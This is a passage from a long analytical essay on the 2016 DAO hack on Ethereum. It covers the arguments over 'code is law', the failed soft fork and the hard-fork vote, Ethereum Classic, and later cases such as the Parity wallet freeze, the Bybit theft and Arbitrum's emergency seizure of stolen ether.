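The best argument for the attacker is that open code gave everyone equal notice. The program was public throughout the sale. As far as anyone knows, the attacker had no private information and found the flaw by reading code that anyone could have read. Investors who didn't read it chose to rely on other people's judgement, and it seems unfair to penalise the one careful reader for that. People also accept insurance policies and software licences unread every day, and nobody could depend on such agreements if not reading them were a way out. Hinkes notes that the law generally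 presumes that people understood the terms they entered into, except where a stronger party imposes grossly unfair terms.

However, an insurance customer who reads the policy will find the flood exclusion stated in words. An investor who read the split function would have found no term promising repeated payments, which result only from the order of the steps and from code that the recipient supplies. Even Slock.it, which had written the program, was still calling the money safe five days before the attack. Although everyone had access to the published code, hardly anyone knew that it allowed repeated payments.

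Equal notice would matter more if the investors had entered a contest to find the flaw. Some companies run such contests, leaving money in a program and inviting strangers to take it if they can. The people who paid into The DAO presumably thought they were joining an investment fund.

### Being able to take the ether and being entitled to it

Morris's version of the third premise is that, in principle, any transaction possible in The DAO's code was within the terms of membership. This treats the ability to make a transaction as entitlement to its proceeds, though people usually keep the two separate. The attacker was plainly able to move the ether, because the network executes any call that passes the program's checks. Whether the attacker was entitled to the ether depends on whether anyone else had a better claim.

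Grimmelmann distinguishes between two ways of enforcing an obligation. The law usually penalises a breach afterwards, whereas a technical system prevents the breach from happening. A vending machine, for example, keeps its sweets behind glass until somebody pays. On the third premise, The DAO had only technical obligations, and anything the program failed to prevent was allowed.

If the agreement permitted whatever the code executed, then nobody could ever have broken it, which is odd. The code would have blocked any forbidden move, so every move that succeeded would have been permitted. Suppose that someone copies an investor's private key and uses it to transfer her tokens. The program cannot distinguish the thief from the owner, so it makes the transfer. On this view, the thief now owns the tokens. A defender of the attacker could reply that the wrong was stealing the key, which happened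 outside the program. That reply is reasonable, but it concedes that a transfer the code accepts can still be wrongful because of facts outside the code.

A better defence starts from the reasons for using smart contracts. Grimmelmann lists three worries about ordinary contracts: people can read the same words differently, someone can bribe or threaten a judge, and a losing party can hide their money or flee. A program that controls the assets directly seems to deal with all three. But if a court can later ask what the programmers wanted, the outcome becomes uncertain again. On this view, the parties gave up arguments about purpose in exchange for a predictable result, and an investor who dislikes one result should not be able to reopen the bargain. People accept similar bargains elsewhere, as when a chess player keeps a win that came from an opponent's oversight.

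A comparison with chess helps to show why this defence suits some uses of The DAO's code better than the attacker's repeated payments. If a fault in a chess website let a player move twice in a row, the website would accept the second move, but most players would say that it wasn't chess. The attacker's payments are more like that double move than like taking an undefended piece, which both players know is part of the game. Some of the strategies that critics had found in The DAO resemble taking the piece. For example, a large investor who waited until the last minute to vote would have used a voting rule that everyone could see, so the other investors would have had a weak complaint.

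Predictability also has a drawback. Kolber argues that a strict commitment to the code as the contract increases "artificial responsibility", by which he means control that people give to a system and cannot easily take back. In Kolber (2018), a short version of his article for an Oxford law blog, he imagines guests locked out of their rooms at an automated hotel and self-driving cars that drive off bridges. If the software's result is always the agreed result, the hotel guests have no complaint. Hardly anyone would knowingly book on those terms, which suggests that most people who defer to a program assume it more or less works.

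### Grimmelmann on what a program means

The arguments so far concern whether the code was the agreement. Grimmelmann questions whether the code has a fixed meaning of its own, which both sides usually take for granted. He begins with a well-known American case about 100,000 pounds of frozen chicken. The buyer thought "chicken" meant a young bird fit for frying, and the seller thought it meant a chicken of any age. The court consulted dictionaries, the negotiations and trade usage, found evidence on both sides, and ruled against the buyer for failing to prove the narrower meaning. A word means what a community of speakers uses it to mean, and speakers can use it differently.

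The meaning of code depends on conventions that people choose and can change. In the programming language Python, the expression 2\*\*3 means two to the power of three, and it gives 8 whatever anyone thinks. But Python's inventor chose the double asterisk for powers and could have chosen it for multiplication, in which case the answer would be 6. Python users have also changed their conventions. The expression 3/2 gives 1 in version 2.7.15, which drops the remainder, and 1.5 in version 3.7.1. The result therefore depends on which version of Python is meant, and that depends on what its users have agreed to run.

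Grimmelmann concludes that no program can determine its own meaning. Something outside the program, such as a manual, a mathematical definition or a working implementation, has to connect the text to a result, and it has authority only because people accept it. Even a mathematical proof depends on this acceptance. It can establish that a program matches its specification under certain rules for the language, but it no longer applies if the community changes those rules.

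This dependence is unusually important on a blockchain because all its users have to follow the same rules at the same time. If they adopt new rules, every program on the ledger runs under them. The DAO's terms referred to code "existing on the Ethereum blockchain", which meant a single ledger when the terms were written. After the hard fork there were two ledgers, and the attacker ended up with nothing on one while the withdrawal stood on the other. Grimmelmann points out that the phrase had become underspecified, and that the popular use of the name "Ethereum" for one ledger does not settle which one the terms meant.

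This argument does not show that the attacker misread the program. On 17 June there was one Ethereum, and every node ran the split function the same way and got the same result, so The DAO had no counterpart to the chicken dispute that day. Grimmelmann himself says that once people have settled on an implementation, a program's meaning is far more definite than that of ordinary language.

The argument is a stronger objection to the letter's complaint about a future fork. If the code gave the attacker the ether, it did so under rules that thousands of people were choosing to apply, and they could choose different ones in July. The attacker relied on the community's practice to give the code any effect, while maintaining that the community's understanding of the fund was irrelevant. A supporter of the finality claim could still say that the users ought to have kept their rules unchanged, but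 that would be a claim about how people should behave, which nobody can derive from The DAO's code.

### The miners' reply

Miners could reply in the letter's own style. They could say that they had carefully examined the code of Ethereum itself, found a feature that lets a miner choose which transactions to put into a block, and decided to use it to leave out the attacker's transactions.

The reply is accurate as a description of the network. The ether was in a child DAO, and the attacker could move it only if a miner included the transaction in a block. The network rejects blocks that contain invalid transactions, but miners can omit valid ones without penalty. The Ethereum Foundation's *Critical update re DAO vulnerability* (2016), published on the day of the attack, proposed a soft fork that would use this discretion. From about block 1,760,000, updated software would treat as invalid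 any transaction that reduced the balance of The DAO or of a child DAO, and no past transaction would change. The version that developers had released by 28 June, described in Hacking Distributed (2016), rejected any transaction that called the attacker's child DAO, which people had started calling the Dark DAO, and any block containing such a transaction. If most miners ran it, the ether would stay where it was, without any change to the code that The DAO's investors had accepted.

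The attacker therefore faces a dilemma. If whatever the code allows is legitimate, the miners may refuse the transaction, and the attacker has no grounds for complaint. If the attacker objects that miners are supposed to process valid transactions, the objection depends on the network's purpose and its users' expectations. The investors can then appeal to the split function's purpose and their own expectations of it.

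The attacker could answer more carefully that the terms made The DAO's code the agreement between its members, and that the miners' software was never part of it. If a contract entitles me to some money, a stranger who blocks the payment wrongs me, however easily he can do it. Hinkes thought that the attacker might ask a court to stop the Ethereum Foundation from promoting a fork, or might sue for interference with rights in the child DAO, although the claim would fail if the ether was stolen. But the attacker's answer avoids the charge of inconsistency only by distinguishing what miners are able to do from what they are entitled to do. The attacker must then prove a right to the ether, because the fact that the program released it is no longer enough.

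The reply is also limited on the miners' side. As it stands, it covers only a soft fork, in which miners use a power they already have. Todd, in *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, explains that a hard fork changes the protocol to permit something it used to forbid, such as moving funds without the signature of the person who controls them. No miner could have done that under the existing rules. The reply extends to a hard fork only if the code includes the community's ability to replace the rules. Kolber considers this reading in a passage that Grimmelmann quotes, which says that those who agreed to follow the code in this broad sense "also agreed to the possibility of a hard fork". The slogan does not specify whether "code" has this broad sense or a narrow one, limited to The DAO's program and the existing protocol. An investor who accepts the narrow sense has not agreed to that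 possibility.

The reply would also justify too much. If miners may freeze the attacker's ether because the protocol lets them, they may freeze anyone's ether for the same reason, including an innocent investor's. The reply works well as an objection to the letter, but a miner who wanted to justify the soft fork would need a different argument, presumably that the ether belonged to other people.

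The contest might not have ended with the miners. Hacking Distributed warned that the soft fork would expose them to denial-of-service attacks, in which someone overloads a system with useless work. Since contracts can call one another, a miner may have to run a long computation before discovering that it touches the Dark DAO, and the miner cannot collect a fee for a transaction that the new rule makes invalid. Anyone could send many such transactions. Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016), published a week later, concluded that the network could resist censorship even by a majority of its miners. The code allowed this attack too, so if permission depends only on what the code allows, each side was in the right until the other made an effective countermove.

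### The white hats' use of the same flaw

The white-hat hackers who moved more than 7 million ether to safety used the same kind of nested calls as the attacker. The ledger alone did not show which calls were the attacker's and which were the rescuers'. When Slock.it first suggested a counter-attack, Hinkes objected that the suggestion treated the attacker's method as a legitimate function of the system. Motherboard described the events of 21 June as even more money disappearing from the fund and discussed them under a heading about who the true white-hat hacker was.

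The rescue slightly helps the attacker's argument, because it is harder to argue that calling the split function repeatedly is wrong in itself when people who wanted to protect the investors did the same. The white hats also lacked permission, since the token holders had not voted for a rescue and the terms did not provide for one. They relied on their own judgement of what the investors would want.

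But that judgement separates them from the attacker. A neighbour may break a window of a burning house to save the paintings and return them to the owner, while a burglar may break the same window and keep them. Nobody thinks the neighbour's conduct excuses the burglar, because people judge the two by what they meant to do with the paintings and what the owner would have wanted. Supporters of the white hats can make the same distinction without approving of the attack.

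The letter's argument is self-defeating because it would also entitle others to take the attacker's ether. By the same reasoning, the white hats had rightfully claimed the 7 million ether and could have kept it all. If they had found a way to join the attacker's child DAO, they could also have used the same flaw to drain it. Because the code would have executed the withdrawals, the attacker would have had to accept the loss of 3,641,694 ether as a reward that somebody else had earned.

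## The hard fork and who had authority to make it

By the end of June 2016, the attacker's ether was in one child DAO and the ether the white-hat group had rescued was in others. The waiting periods prevented any withdrawals until July, so the people who ran Ethereum had a few weeks to decide whether to intervene. They had no agreed procedure for such a decision, and much of the later dispute was about who was entitled to make it.

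### Three options

One option was to do nothing and let the attacker and the white hats keep chasing each other through child DAOs. Hacking Distributed estimated on 28 June that investors would then lose between 30% and 100% of their money.

A soft fork would have frozen the ether where it was. On the day of the attack, Buterin had presented this as a way to gain time to discuss whether token holders could recover their money. If the freeze held, the attacker would get nothing and, by Hacking Distributed's figures, the white hats could return about 0.70 ether for each ether invested.

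A hard fork could return everything, but only by taking ether out of accounts without the signature of whoever controlled them.

### Why the soft fork failed

The developers let the miners decide on the soft fork. Szilágyi (2016), in *DAO Wars*, announced a new version of Geth, the Ethereum Foundation's software for running a node. Miners voted through the gas limit, the cap on computation in one block, which each miner can move slightly up or down. Supporters ran Geth with an option that lowered the limit from 4.7 million towards about 3.14 million, and miners who did not update counted as opponents. If the limit was 4 million or less at block 1,800,000, due around 30 June, every miner with the new software would start blocking withdrawals, including those who had voted against the soft fork.

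The freeze would have covered every child DAO, even those of investors who had left honestly. Szilágyi proposed to release them with a later patch. He also said that the new version did not amount to consent to a hard fork.

The soft fork to freeze the funds looked likely to pass until 28 June, when Tjaden Hess, River Keefer and Emin Gün Sirer described its flaw on Hacking Distributed. Ethereum normally charges for computation even if a transaction fails halfway, which protects miners from useless work. But a transaction that the soft fork kept out of a block would pay nothing for the computation miners had already done.

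Their example was a program that computes a million digests before it makes the forbidden call to the attacker's child DAO. The sender could repeat this at almost no cost. Miners process the best-paying transactions first, so he could also get priority by offering an enormous fee that he would never have to pay. Nobody could steal ether this way, but most blocks would be empty or nearly empty.

The three researchers found no good fix in the time available. Miners could search each program for the child DAO's address, but a program can compute the address as it runs, and no method can predict what every program will do without running it. Ordinary nodes could test transactions before passing them to miners, but a program could run harmlessly until a certain block and then make the forbidden call. Lowering the limit on computation in each transaction would reduce the damage but not remove the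 cause. The researchers worried most about people who might bet against ether and then attack the network to lower its price.

Lange (2016) confirmed the flaw for the Foundation the same day in *Security Alert*. He suggested that miners vote down the soft fork until somebody found a better solution. He saw no immediate urgency because, as far as the developers knew, nobody could withdraw the ether before 14 July. According to the DAO Wiki, miners raised the gas limit above 4 million almost at once, and 30 June passed without a soft fork.

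### What the hard fork changed

On 15 July, *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016) set out the plan for a hard fork. The developers had compiled a list, as of block 1,880,000, of The DAO, all its child DAOs, and the extraBalance accounts, which held what late buyers had paid above the opening price. At the start of block 1,920,000, the new software would move all the ether in these accounts to a refund contract called WithdrawDAO. Miners reached that block on 20 July, and *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) put the amount moved at about 12 million ether.

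The refund contract paid one ether for every 100 DAO tokens. Detrio (2017), in *EIP-779*, reproduces its code, which has only two functions. The first looks up the caller's tokens, takes them, and then sends the ether. This is the order that the split function should have followed, and the programmers also paid with `send` this time. The second function pays a trustee whatever the contract holds beyond what it still owes:

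surplus = ether in the contract + value of tokens already returned − value of all tokens

where each token has a value of 0.01 ether. The trustee was to use this surplus for people whom the simple exchange did not cover. Late buyers were owed the difference between their price and one ether per 100 tokens. Investors who had split off honestly had given up their tokens, so they also depended on the trustee, even though the fork had emptied their child DAOs too.

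The refund went to whoever held the tokens at the time of the claim. Someone who had invested in May and sold at a loss after the attack received nothing from the contract, while whoever bought those tokens could collect the full amount.

The hard fork left the existing ledger entries in place, including the attacker's withdrawals, which anyone can still look up, and a month of payments by people who had nothing to do with The DAO. A rewind would have erased those payments by discarding every block since 17 June. People often describe the fork as a rewind anyway. Fortune (2016) called it "a full rollback" that removed about 12 million ether from the hackers' accounts, although the white hats had held most of that ether.

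Detrio calls the fork an "irregular state change". It changed only the balances of the listed accounts, once and without a transaction, and left the rules for transactions and contracts unchanged. Old software did not make the transfer, so it calculated different balances and could not accept the new blocks. The Ethereum Foundation's current network specification still contains the transfer, in *ethereum.forks.dao_fork*, because a computer recalculating the ledger from the beginning has to repeat it at block 1,920,000.

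### The votes

Wilcke wrote that neither the Foundation nor any other single body could make the decision, so the Foundation would turn to the community. It used Carbonvote, a website where people voted from their Ethereum accounts, with each vote weighted by the amount of ether in the account. The tally at block 1,894,000, on about 16 July, would determine whether Geth followed the fork by default.

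| | Ether | Share of votes | Share of all ether |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the fork | 3,964,516 | 87.28% | 4.8% |
| Against | 577,899 | 12.72% | 0.7% |
| Did not vote | about 77.5 million | – | 94.5% |

The percentages also appear in *Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* (2019), which attributes the votes to The DAO's token holders. The voters were actually ether holders, and DAO tokens did not count. The 12 million ether in The DAO and its child DAOs could not be used to vote. Excluding it from the total raises turnout only from 5.5% to about 6.5%.

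A single account cast roughly a million ether in favour, about a quarter of the yes vote. Without those votes, the majority would still have been about 84%, so this voter did not decide the result.

Miners gave separate signals through their pools, groups that combine their computing power and share the payments. At one large pool, Ethermine, miners with 75% of the participating computing power voted for the fork, while at its sister pool, Ethpool, miners with 65% voted against it. Ethpool supported the fork anyway, because the other major pools did and its miners would probably have earned nothing on a chain that everyone else had left. Its vote may not have reflected its regular members' opinions, since one miner reported that somebody had rented his machines at about 50% above the usual return, apparently to vote no.

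On 20 July, roughly 85% of miners worked on the forked chain, by Buterin's estimate. This is good evidence that most miners accepted the fork, but the Ethpool case suggests that some were following the majority rather than expressing a view.

*The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity* (2025) describes the fork as an emergency intervention that a small set of influential people coordinated, and that miners, exchanges, developers and users then ratified by adopting it. This is more accurate than *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022), which says Carbonvote "finalised" the fork. Strictly speaking, Carbonvote only set a default.

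### The people who prepared the decision

The developers had more influence than any voter. They chose which accounts to list, wrote the refund contract, set the date and decided what the Carbonvote result would control. Any user could refuse the fork, but someone who installed the latest Geth got it unless they started the program with the option `--oppose-dao-fork`.

Exchanges also had a say, because many people kept their coins there. Before the fork, Arvicco (2016) warned in *Let's keep the original censorship-resistant Ethereum going!* that some exchanges had already announced they would return only one type of coin to customers.

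Several of these people had ties to The DAO. Buterin, who had proposed the freeze and reported the fork for the Foundation, was one of The DAO's curators. Gerard cites a Slock.it announcement that also lists Alex van de Sande, another Ethereum developer, as a curator. Detrio refers to the full specification of the fork, which was on the blog of Slock.it, the company that had written the faulty code. Fortune reported an objection that influential supporters of the fork had money in The DAO. It is hard to establish how much they had, because the ledger records accounts, not names, and an investor could hold tokens in one account and vote from another.

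### The case for the fork

The simplest argument for the fork is that the attacker had stolen the money and the network could return it. The Foundation's specification still refers to "the stolen funds". Not all opponents denied the theft. The founding declaration of Ethereum Classic (2016), the chain that continued without the fork, concedes that rescuing The DAO "felt right" at first glance. But it also calls the attacker "alleged" and asks who can decide between right and wrong in a global community where people have different laws and customs.

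That worry is reasonable in many disputes but less convincing here, because few legal systems would let a stranger keep money obtained by collecting the same share of a fund hundreds of times. The objection is stronger when it is about who should judge. Arvicco thought the courts should deal with the crime, but a supporter of the fork could answer that a court would have had trouble reaching an unidentified attacker.

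Supporters could also point to the amount the attacker took, which was about 4.4% of all ether, out of the roughly 14% The DAO had held. Hacking Distributed noted that the investors were among the earliest and most optimistic users of a new technology, and it expected a large loss to set back smart contracts in general. Ethereum's developers also already planned to replace mining with a system in which control over new blocks depends on how much ether a person holds, so a hostile holder of 4.4% might later have had some influence over the ledger.

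This argument unfairly favours large victims. Someone who lost ten ether to a faulty contract in 2016 had as good a claim to the money as any investor in The DAO, but nobody would have split the network to recover it. Opponents called the fork a "bailout", likening it to government rescues of banks considered too big to fail.

The timing provides a better argument for the fork. A thief can usually move stolen coins within minutes, and a fork would then have to take them from people who had accepted them in good faith. The DAO's holding period had kept the ether in a known set of accounts. Hacking Distributed took no position on the ideology of a hard fork, but called it the "cleanest, simplest, and most secure option" on technical grounds. The timing also limits the fork's force as a precedent, because few thefts leave the money within reach for five weeks.

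Nobody had to accept the fork. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) committed the Ethereum Foundation's resources to the new chain but added that the Foundation had never opposed others running the Ethereum code on their own chains.

### The case against the fork

Ethereum Classic's main objection rested on the finality claim, that nobody may reverse a result on the ledger for any reason. Its declaration quotes Ethereum's promise that programs would run "exactly as programmed", with no possibility of fraud, censorship or outside interference. People had built on the network because of that promise, and the Foundation's developers broke it as soon as keeping it became expensive. Ethereum Classic (2025) puts the principle more strongly in its anniversary history: "Immutability must be unconditional — or it is meaningless."

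Supporters of the fork could reply that the same sentence also contains a promise that there will be no fraud. On 17 June the program ran exactly as written, yet thousands of people lost money to a trick. A guarantee can also be meaningful even if it is conditional, just as people rely on constitutions that can be amended because amendments are rare and difficult. But this only partly answers the objection, since a constitution usually sets out in advance how it can be amended, and Ethereum had no such rule in 2016.

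The declaration next objected that the fork violated neutrality, which it called fungibility. One unit of a currency should be as good as any other, but the attacker's ether had become worth less than other people's because a majority disapproved of how he got it. The fork did not mark individual coins, and any ether that left the refund contract was as good as the rest. The underlying concern is still fair, because after July 2016 a holder's ether was safe only as long as most of the network did not object strongly enough to take it.

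Others worried about precedent. Once people know that a ledger can be changed, they may ask for another change, and governments may demand one. *Initial Crypto-asset Offerings* draws this conclusion from the vote and quotes the legal scholar Primavera De Filippi, who says hard forks prove that "the ideal of a purely trustless technology is nothing more than an ideal". Later victims did ask for changes, with much less success. The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* presents the precedent as a gain. It says the fork gave rise to what Buterin calls Ethereum's "social layer", the people who together uphold and define the network's priorities. Gabriel Shapiro, a lawyer interviewed by The Block, argues that other chains have either not faced such a test or split over it. Ethereum also split, although the larger part stayed together.

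Arvicco also argued that the Foundation was rescuing a favoured project. He said "special interests" controlled the Foundation and were forcing through a bailout against a principled minority. He accepted forks that repair the platform, but opposed this one because Ethereum had worked correctly and only a program running on it had failed. Wilcke had already noted in his post that the Foundation did not develop The DAO. That was true, but the two were not really separate, since Buterin was one of The DAO's curators. It is hard to believe that an equally large fund run by strangers would have received the same consideration.

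### Consent and fair procedure

The DAO's terms did not mention a hard fork, so investors could hardly have agreed to one when they bought their tokens. Ether holders who had never invested had not even agreed to those terms. If the decision rested on consent, that consent has to come from what people did in July.

The Carbonvote result is weak evidence of consent. The majority was large, but it represented less than 5% of the ether supply, and people who didn't vote may have been content, uninformed or inattentive. Installing the new software is better evidence, since the fork had no effect on a computer until its owner did so, but the default still counted inattentive users as supporters. In the soft-fork vote, inattentive miners had counted as opponents. Within three weeks, the developers had shifted the burden of acting from supporters to opponents, and for a more drastic measure.

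The procedure was also poor. Ethereum Classic's declaration complains that the Foundation had first called Carbonvote "unofficial" and then reversed itself a day before the decision. The dates support this, since Wilcke announced the vote's role on 15 July and the count took place about a day later. Arvicco put the opposition on Carbonvote at 19% on 15 July, so even the final day may have changed the figures.

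Wilcke blamed the lack of time, and there was a real deadline, since the attacker could have taken the first payout around 28 July. But the soft fork had failed by 30 June. The Foundation could have announced then that Carbonvote would set the default, giving holders two weeks' notice instead of one day. With a margin of nearly seven to one, more notice would probably not have changed the result, but it would have made the result much harder to dispute.

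### Conflicts of interest

A judge who had invested in The DAO would have had to recuse themselves. Nobody in Ethereum had a duty to do this, and it would have been difficult because the developers who understood the problem best had often helped with the fund. Buterin's role as a curator gave him a reputation to protect, whether or not he stood to recover any money.

The opponents had financial interests too. Every holder of ether would also get coins on the old chain, and these would be worth something only if enough people kept that chain running. In a call for support, Arvicco told traders of "interesting arbitrage opportunities". Someone who had bet against ether would also have gained from a failed rescue.

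These interests make it less convincing to describe the outcome as a community's neutral judgement, though they do not show that either side was wrong. Each developer who worked on the fork could easily have published a statement saying whether they held tokens.

### The freedom to leave

The fork does best when judged by whether people who disagreed could opt out. Shareholders who lose a vote usually have to accept the decision or sell, but people who held ether before block 1,920,000 could use either chain afterwards, or both. In most computer networks, a split is a fault that engineers try to repair. Kiffer, Levin and Mislove, however, point out in *Stick a fork in it* that blockchains depend on deliberate forks to introduce changes, and that users may disagree about them.

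The dissenters, however, lost the name, most of the developers and most of the miners. The Foundation had also released the fork without protection against replay attacks, which the declaration listed among its grievances. A transaction signed for one chain was also valid on the other, so someone who received ether on the new chain could copy the transaction to the old one and collect the sender's coins there. Motherboard reported that customers did this to the exchange Coinbase within days, withdrawing ether and getting the same amount in the classic currency. Buterin advised users to separate their coins with a special contract and suggested that the old chain should change its own transaction format.

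The freedom to leave protects people who dislike a rule change much more than it protects someone whose money the change takes. An innocent owner in the attacker's position would have kept coins only on the chain that most people had left, where they were worth a fraction of what he had lost. The split therefore answers the complaint that the majority forced its rules on the minority, but it cannot justify taking ether from a particular account. Any justification for that depends on the claim that the ether belonged to the investors.

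### Two chains

The old chain kept running after the fork, though few people had expected it to last. Arvicco and others had begun organising before the fork, and Ethereum Classic's anniversary history reports that some miners with no stake in The DAO moved their computing power to the old chain. Within days, the exchange Poloniex began trading the old chain's currency, ETC. CoinDesk's *Ethereum's Two Ethereums Explained* valued ether at about $12 at the time of the fork and ETC at about $2 shortly afterwards.

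The withdrawal stood on Ethereum Classic, so the attacker had about 3.6 million ETC there. At $2 each, they were worth around $7 million, compared with the $55 million the ether had been worth on 17 June. The white hats also held the ETC corresponding to the ether they had rescued. In August 2016 they moved 2.9 million ETC to Poloniex and tried to exchange it for ether. Poloniex froze most of it and returned it at the end of the month. The white hats then set up a refund contract on Ethereum Classic, so investors could recover money on both chains.

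The declaration, published on 13 August, adopted "code is law" as a principle and allowed forks only to upgrade the technology. Ethereum Classic has changed its rules many times since then. In 2017 its users adopted a limit of about 210.7 million total coins, which probably affected holders more than the fate of The DAO did. The limit is consistent with the declaration because it changed the rule for issuing future coins and left existing balances alone. But on Ethereum Classic, as on Ethereum, what counts as an upgrade still depends on what people agree to run.

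Finality also depends on how hard it is to rewrite the ledger. Ethereum Classic, whose supporters promised never to change its ledger, had far fewer miners than Ethereum and was easier to overpower. In January 2019 and again in August 2020, attackers gained most of its computing power, replaced recent blocks and spent the same coins twice. Losses were about $1.1 million in 2019 and more than $7 million in 2020. An exchange that had accepted the coins lost the payment, though a defender of the chain could say that outsiders did this against its principles, whereas Ethereum's users had agreed to the one change to their ledger.

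Both chains were still running in November 2026. Ethereum stopped using mining in 2022, and Ethereum Classic is now the largest smart-contract network that still uses it. Ethereum Classic has about 515 nodes and has averaged roughly 35,000 transactions a day over its lifetime. A table of twenty cryptocurrency prices beside Harrison (2026), *Security Alliance's latest funding bids lag by 88% despite on-chain crime wave*, lists ether at $1,673 on 24 November and omits Ethereum Classic's coin, ETC.

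### The unclaimed ether

Most investors collected their refunds quickly. By Buterin's count, the refund contract had paid out about 4.5 million ether by the time he announced the fork on 20 July. The harder cases took longer, and some people never came forward. The largest unclaimed amount is in the extraBalance, which holds the extra ether that late buyers paid for their tokens. Unchained's *TheDAO to Become New $220 Million Ethereum Security Fund* (2026) explains that the price rose during the sale from 1 ether per 100 tokens to 1.05 and finally 1.5. In January 2026, the extraBalance still held about 70,500 ether. The curators controlled another 4,600 ether, much of it in DAO tokens that people had sent to the wrong contract.

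According to DL News' *TheDAO returns with $220m to fund Ethereum security*, a 2016 blog post promised that anything unclaimed after 31 January 2017 would support smart contract security. Almost everyone had forgotten the promise when a pseudonymous researcher called Fade found the post while looking through old contracts and proposed carrying it out. On 29 January 2026, the curators announced TheDAO Security Fund, then worth about $220 million.

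The fund plans to stake 69,420 ether, locking it up to help run the network in return for payment, and to spend the income. Gitcoin's *TheDAO Security Fund* (2026) puts that income at about $8 million a year and states that the fund will honour claims from the original token holders indefinitely. The 4,600 ether is available for grants immediately. Users will help choose the projects by voting, and the Ethereum Foundation sets the conditions for applying. The seven curators include Buterin, van de Sande and Griff Green, who coordinated the rescue in 2016.

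The owners of the money have not agreed to any of this, and many of them probably don't know they are owed anything. Staking is a sensible compromise, since it uses the income and keeps the principal for people who may still claim it. The grants from the 4,600 ether are harder to justify, because once that money is spent, anyone with a claim to it depends on the fund being willing to replace it.

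The fund's value also fell considerably within its first year. At the November price, its ether was worth about $126 million, and the same rate of return would bring in between $4 million and $5 million a year. Harrison reported that month that the Security Alliance was struggling to raise money. The group responds to thefts on Ethereum and is the kind of organisation the fund was meant to support.

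## Later requests to override the ledger

Victims of several large losses since 2016 have asked for changes to Ethereum's ledger, and none has succeeded. The July 2016 fork has so far been an exception on Ethereum itself. Interventions have continued on networks built on top of Ethereum, some of which give a small group of people emergency powers.

### The Parity wallets

Parity Technologies made software for running Ethereum nodes and also wrote a popular wallet contract. Several people could own one of these wallets together, and it paid out only when enough of them approved. Each wallet held its owners' ether but little code, which saved on fees. It passed their instructions to a shared library, a single contract with the payment logic. In July 2017 a thief took about 150,000 ether through a flaw in the wallet code, and Parity put a corrected library on the ledger.

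The corrected library was also a working wallet, and Parity had not given it an owner. On 6 November 2017, a user known as devops199 became its owner by calling the library's function for setting a wallet's owners, then called a function named "kill", which deleted the library. The wallets that depended on it still held their ether, but the code that could pay it out was gone. The deletion froze 513,774 ether in 587 wallets. devops199 reported it on Parity's code repository and described it as an accident. A contributor had suggested in August that Parity give the library an owner, but the company considered this a minor convenience and put it off.

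In April 2018, Afri Schoedon of Parity formally requested a hard fork in Ethereum Improvement Proposal 999 (EIP-999). The fork would put a corrected library at the old address, so the wallets would work again without any ether having to move.

Ether holders voted for a week that month. By amount of ether, about 55% opposed the proposal, 39% supported it, and the rest were neutral. By number of accounts, the vote was closer, at 330 to 300. The vote was not binding. The developers could not agree to include EIP-999 in an upgrade, Parity announced that it did not intend to split the chain, and the ether is still frozen.

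| | The DAO | Parity wallets |
|---|---|---|
| Ether affected | About 12 million in the fund, of which the attacker took 3.6 million | 513,774 |
| Share of all ether | About 14%, of which the attacker took 4.4% | About 0.5% |
| Value at the time | About $150 million when the sale closed | About $150 million |
| Deadline | The attacker's first possible payout, around 28 July 2016 | None |
| Wrongdoer | An attacker who stood to keep the ether | A user who took nothing |
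| Victims | An estimated 10,000 to 20,000 investors | Owners of 587 wallets |

In one respect Parity had the better case, because EIP-999, unlike the 2016 fork, would have taken nothing from anybody. Nobody disputed who owned the frozen ether or that the owners wanted access to it. Anyone who had supported the 2016 fork simply because a program had defeated its users' intent should have found EIP-999 easier to accept.

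The differences in the table probably explain much of the opposition. There was no thief or deadline, so refusing hurt only the owners, one of whom, the Web3 Foundation, owned about 60% of the ether. Gavin Wood, a co-founder of Ethereum, had founded both the foundation and Parity, so opponents saw the proposal as a favour to insiders who had written faulty code twice. By 2018, people had also seen one fork produce a rival chain. A single comparison can't show which of these reasons mattered most.

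In February 2018, a group of developers also tried to turn the exception into a procedure by proposing EIP-867, a standard format for recovery requests. Yoichi Hirai, one of the editors who processed EIPs, resigned over it because he feared that approving it might break Japanese law on tampering with electronic records. The proposal went no further.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, hackers took about 401,000 ether, worth nearly $1.5 billion, from the exchange Bybit. They had altered the web page Bybit's staff used to approve transfers, so the staff signed a transaction that gave away control of the wallet. The FBI blamed North Korea.

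Arthur Hayes, a co-founder of the exchange BitMEX, publicly asked Vitalik Buterin whether he would support rolling back the chain. Hayes said he would accept a rollback because the community had already voted against immutability in 2016. Opponents of the 2016 fork had warned that people would cite it as a precedent. But the 2016 vote covered only one list of accounts, and EIP-999 had since failed.

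Tim Beiko, who coordinated Ethereum's developers for the Ethereum Foundation, gave practical reasons for refusing. The thieves could move Bybit's ether immediately and were already passing it through other accounts and trading services, whereas the holding period had trapped The DAO's ether. A true rollback would also cancel other people's sales after one side had paid in dollars or on another blockchain. Ethereum also had no fault for a fork to repair, since the network had received what looked like a valid transaction.

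Bybit covered its customers' losses with loans and its own money, which made the request less urgent. Beiko's reasons are convincing in Bybit's case, but they do not rule out a second fork if stolen ether were trapped in a few known accounts again.

### Delegated power on Arbitrum

The Arbitrum One network processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and records the results there. Holders of its token, ARB, form the Arbitrum DAO, which votes on changes to the network and elects a Security Council of twelve people. Any nine council members can upgrade the core contracts immediately in an emergency. Griff Green, who coordinated the rescue of The DAO's ether in 2016, was a member of the council in 2026.

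The council used this power after a theft from Kelp, a company that accepts ether and issues a token called rsETH as a receipt. Holders move rsETH between networks through a bridge, which is supposed to release tokens on Ethereum only after the same number have been destroyed elsewhere. CryptoPotato's *Arbitrum Freezes $70 Million in ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* describes how, on 18 April 2026, attackers compromised servers that the bridge relied on and got it to approve a fraudulent message. The bridge then released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million. The thieves used most of the rsETH as collateral to borrow ether from the lending service Aave, and 30,766 of the borrowed ether ended up in an account on Arbitrum One.

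Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains how the council took the ether. A single transaction on Ethereum carried out three steps, all of which had to succeed:

1. It replaced the Inbox contract, which receives messages for Arbitrum One, with a version that could send a transaction in another account's name.
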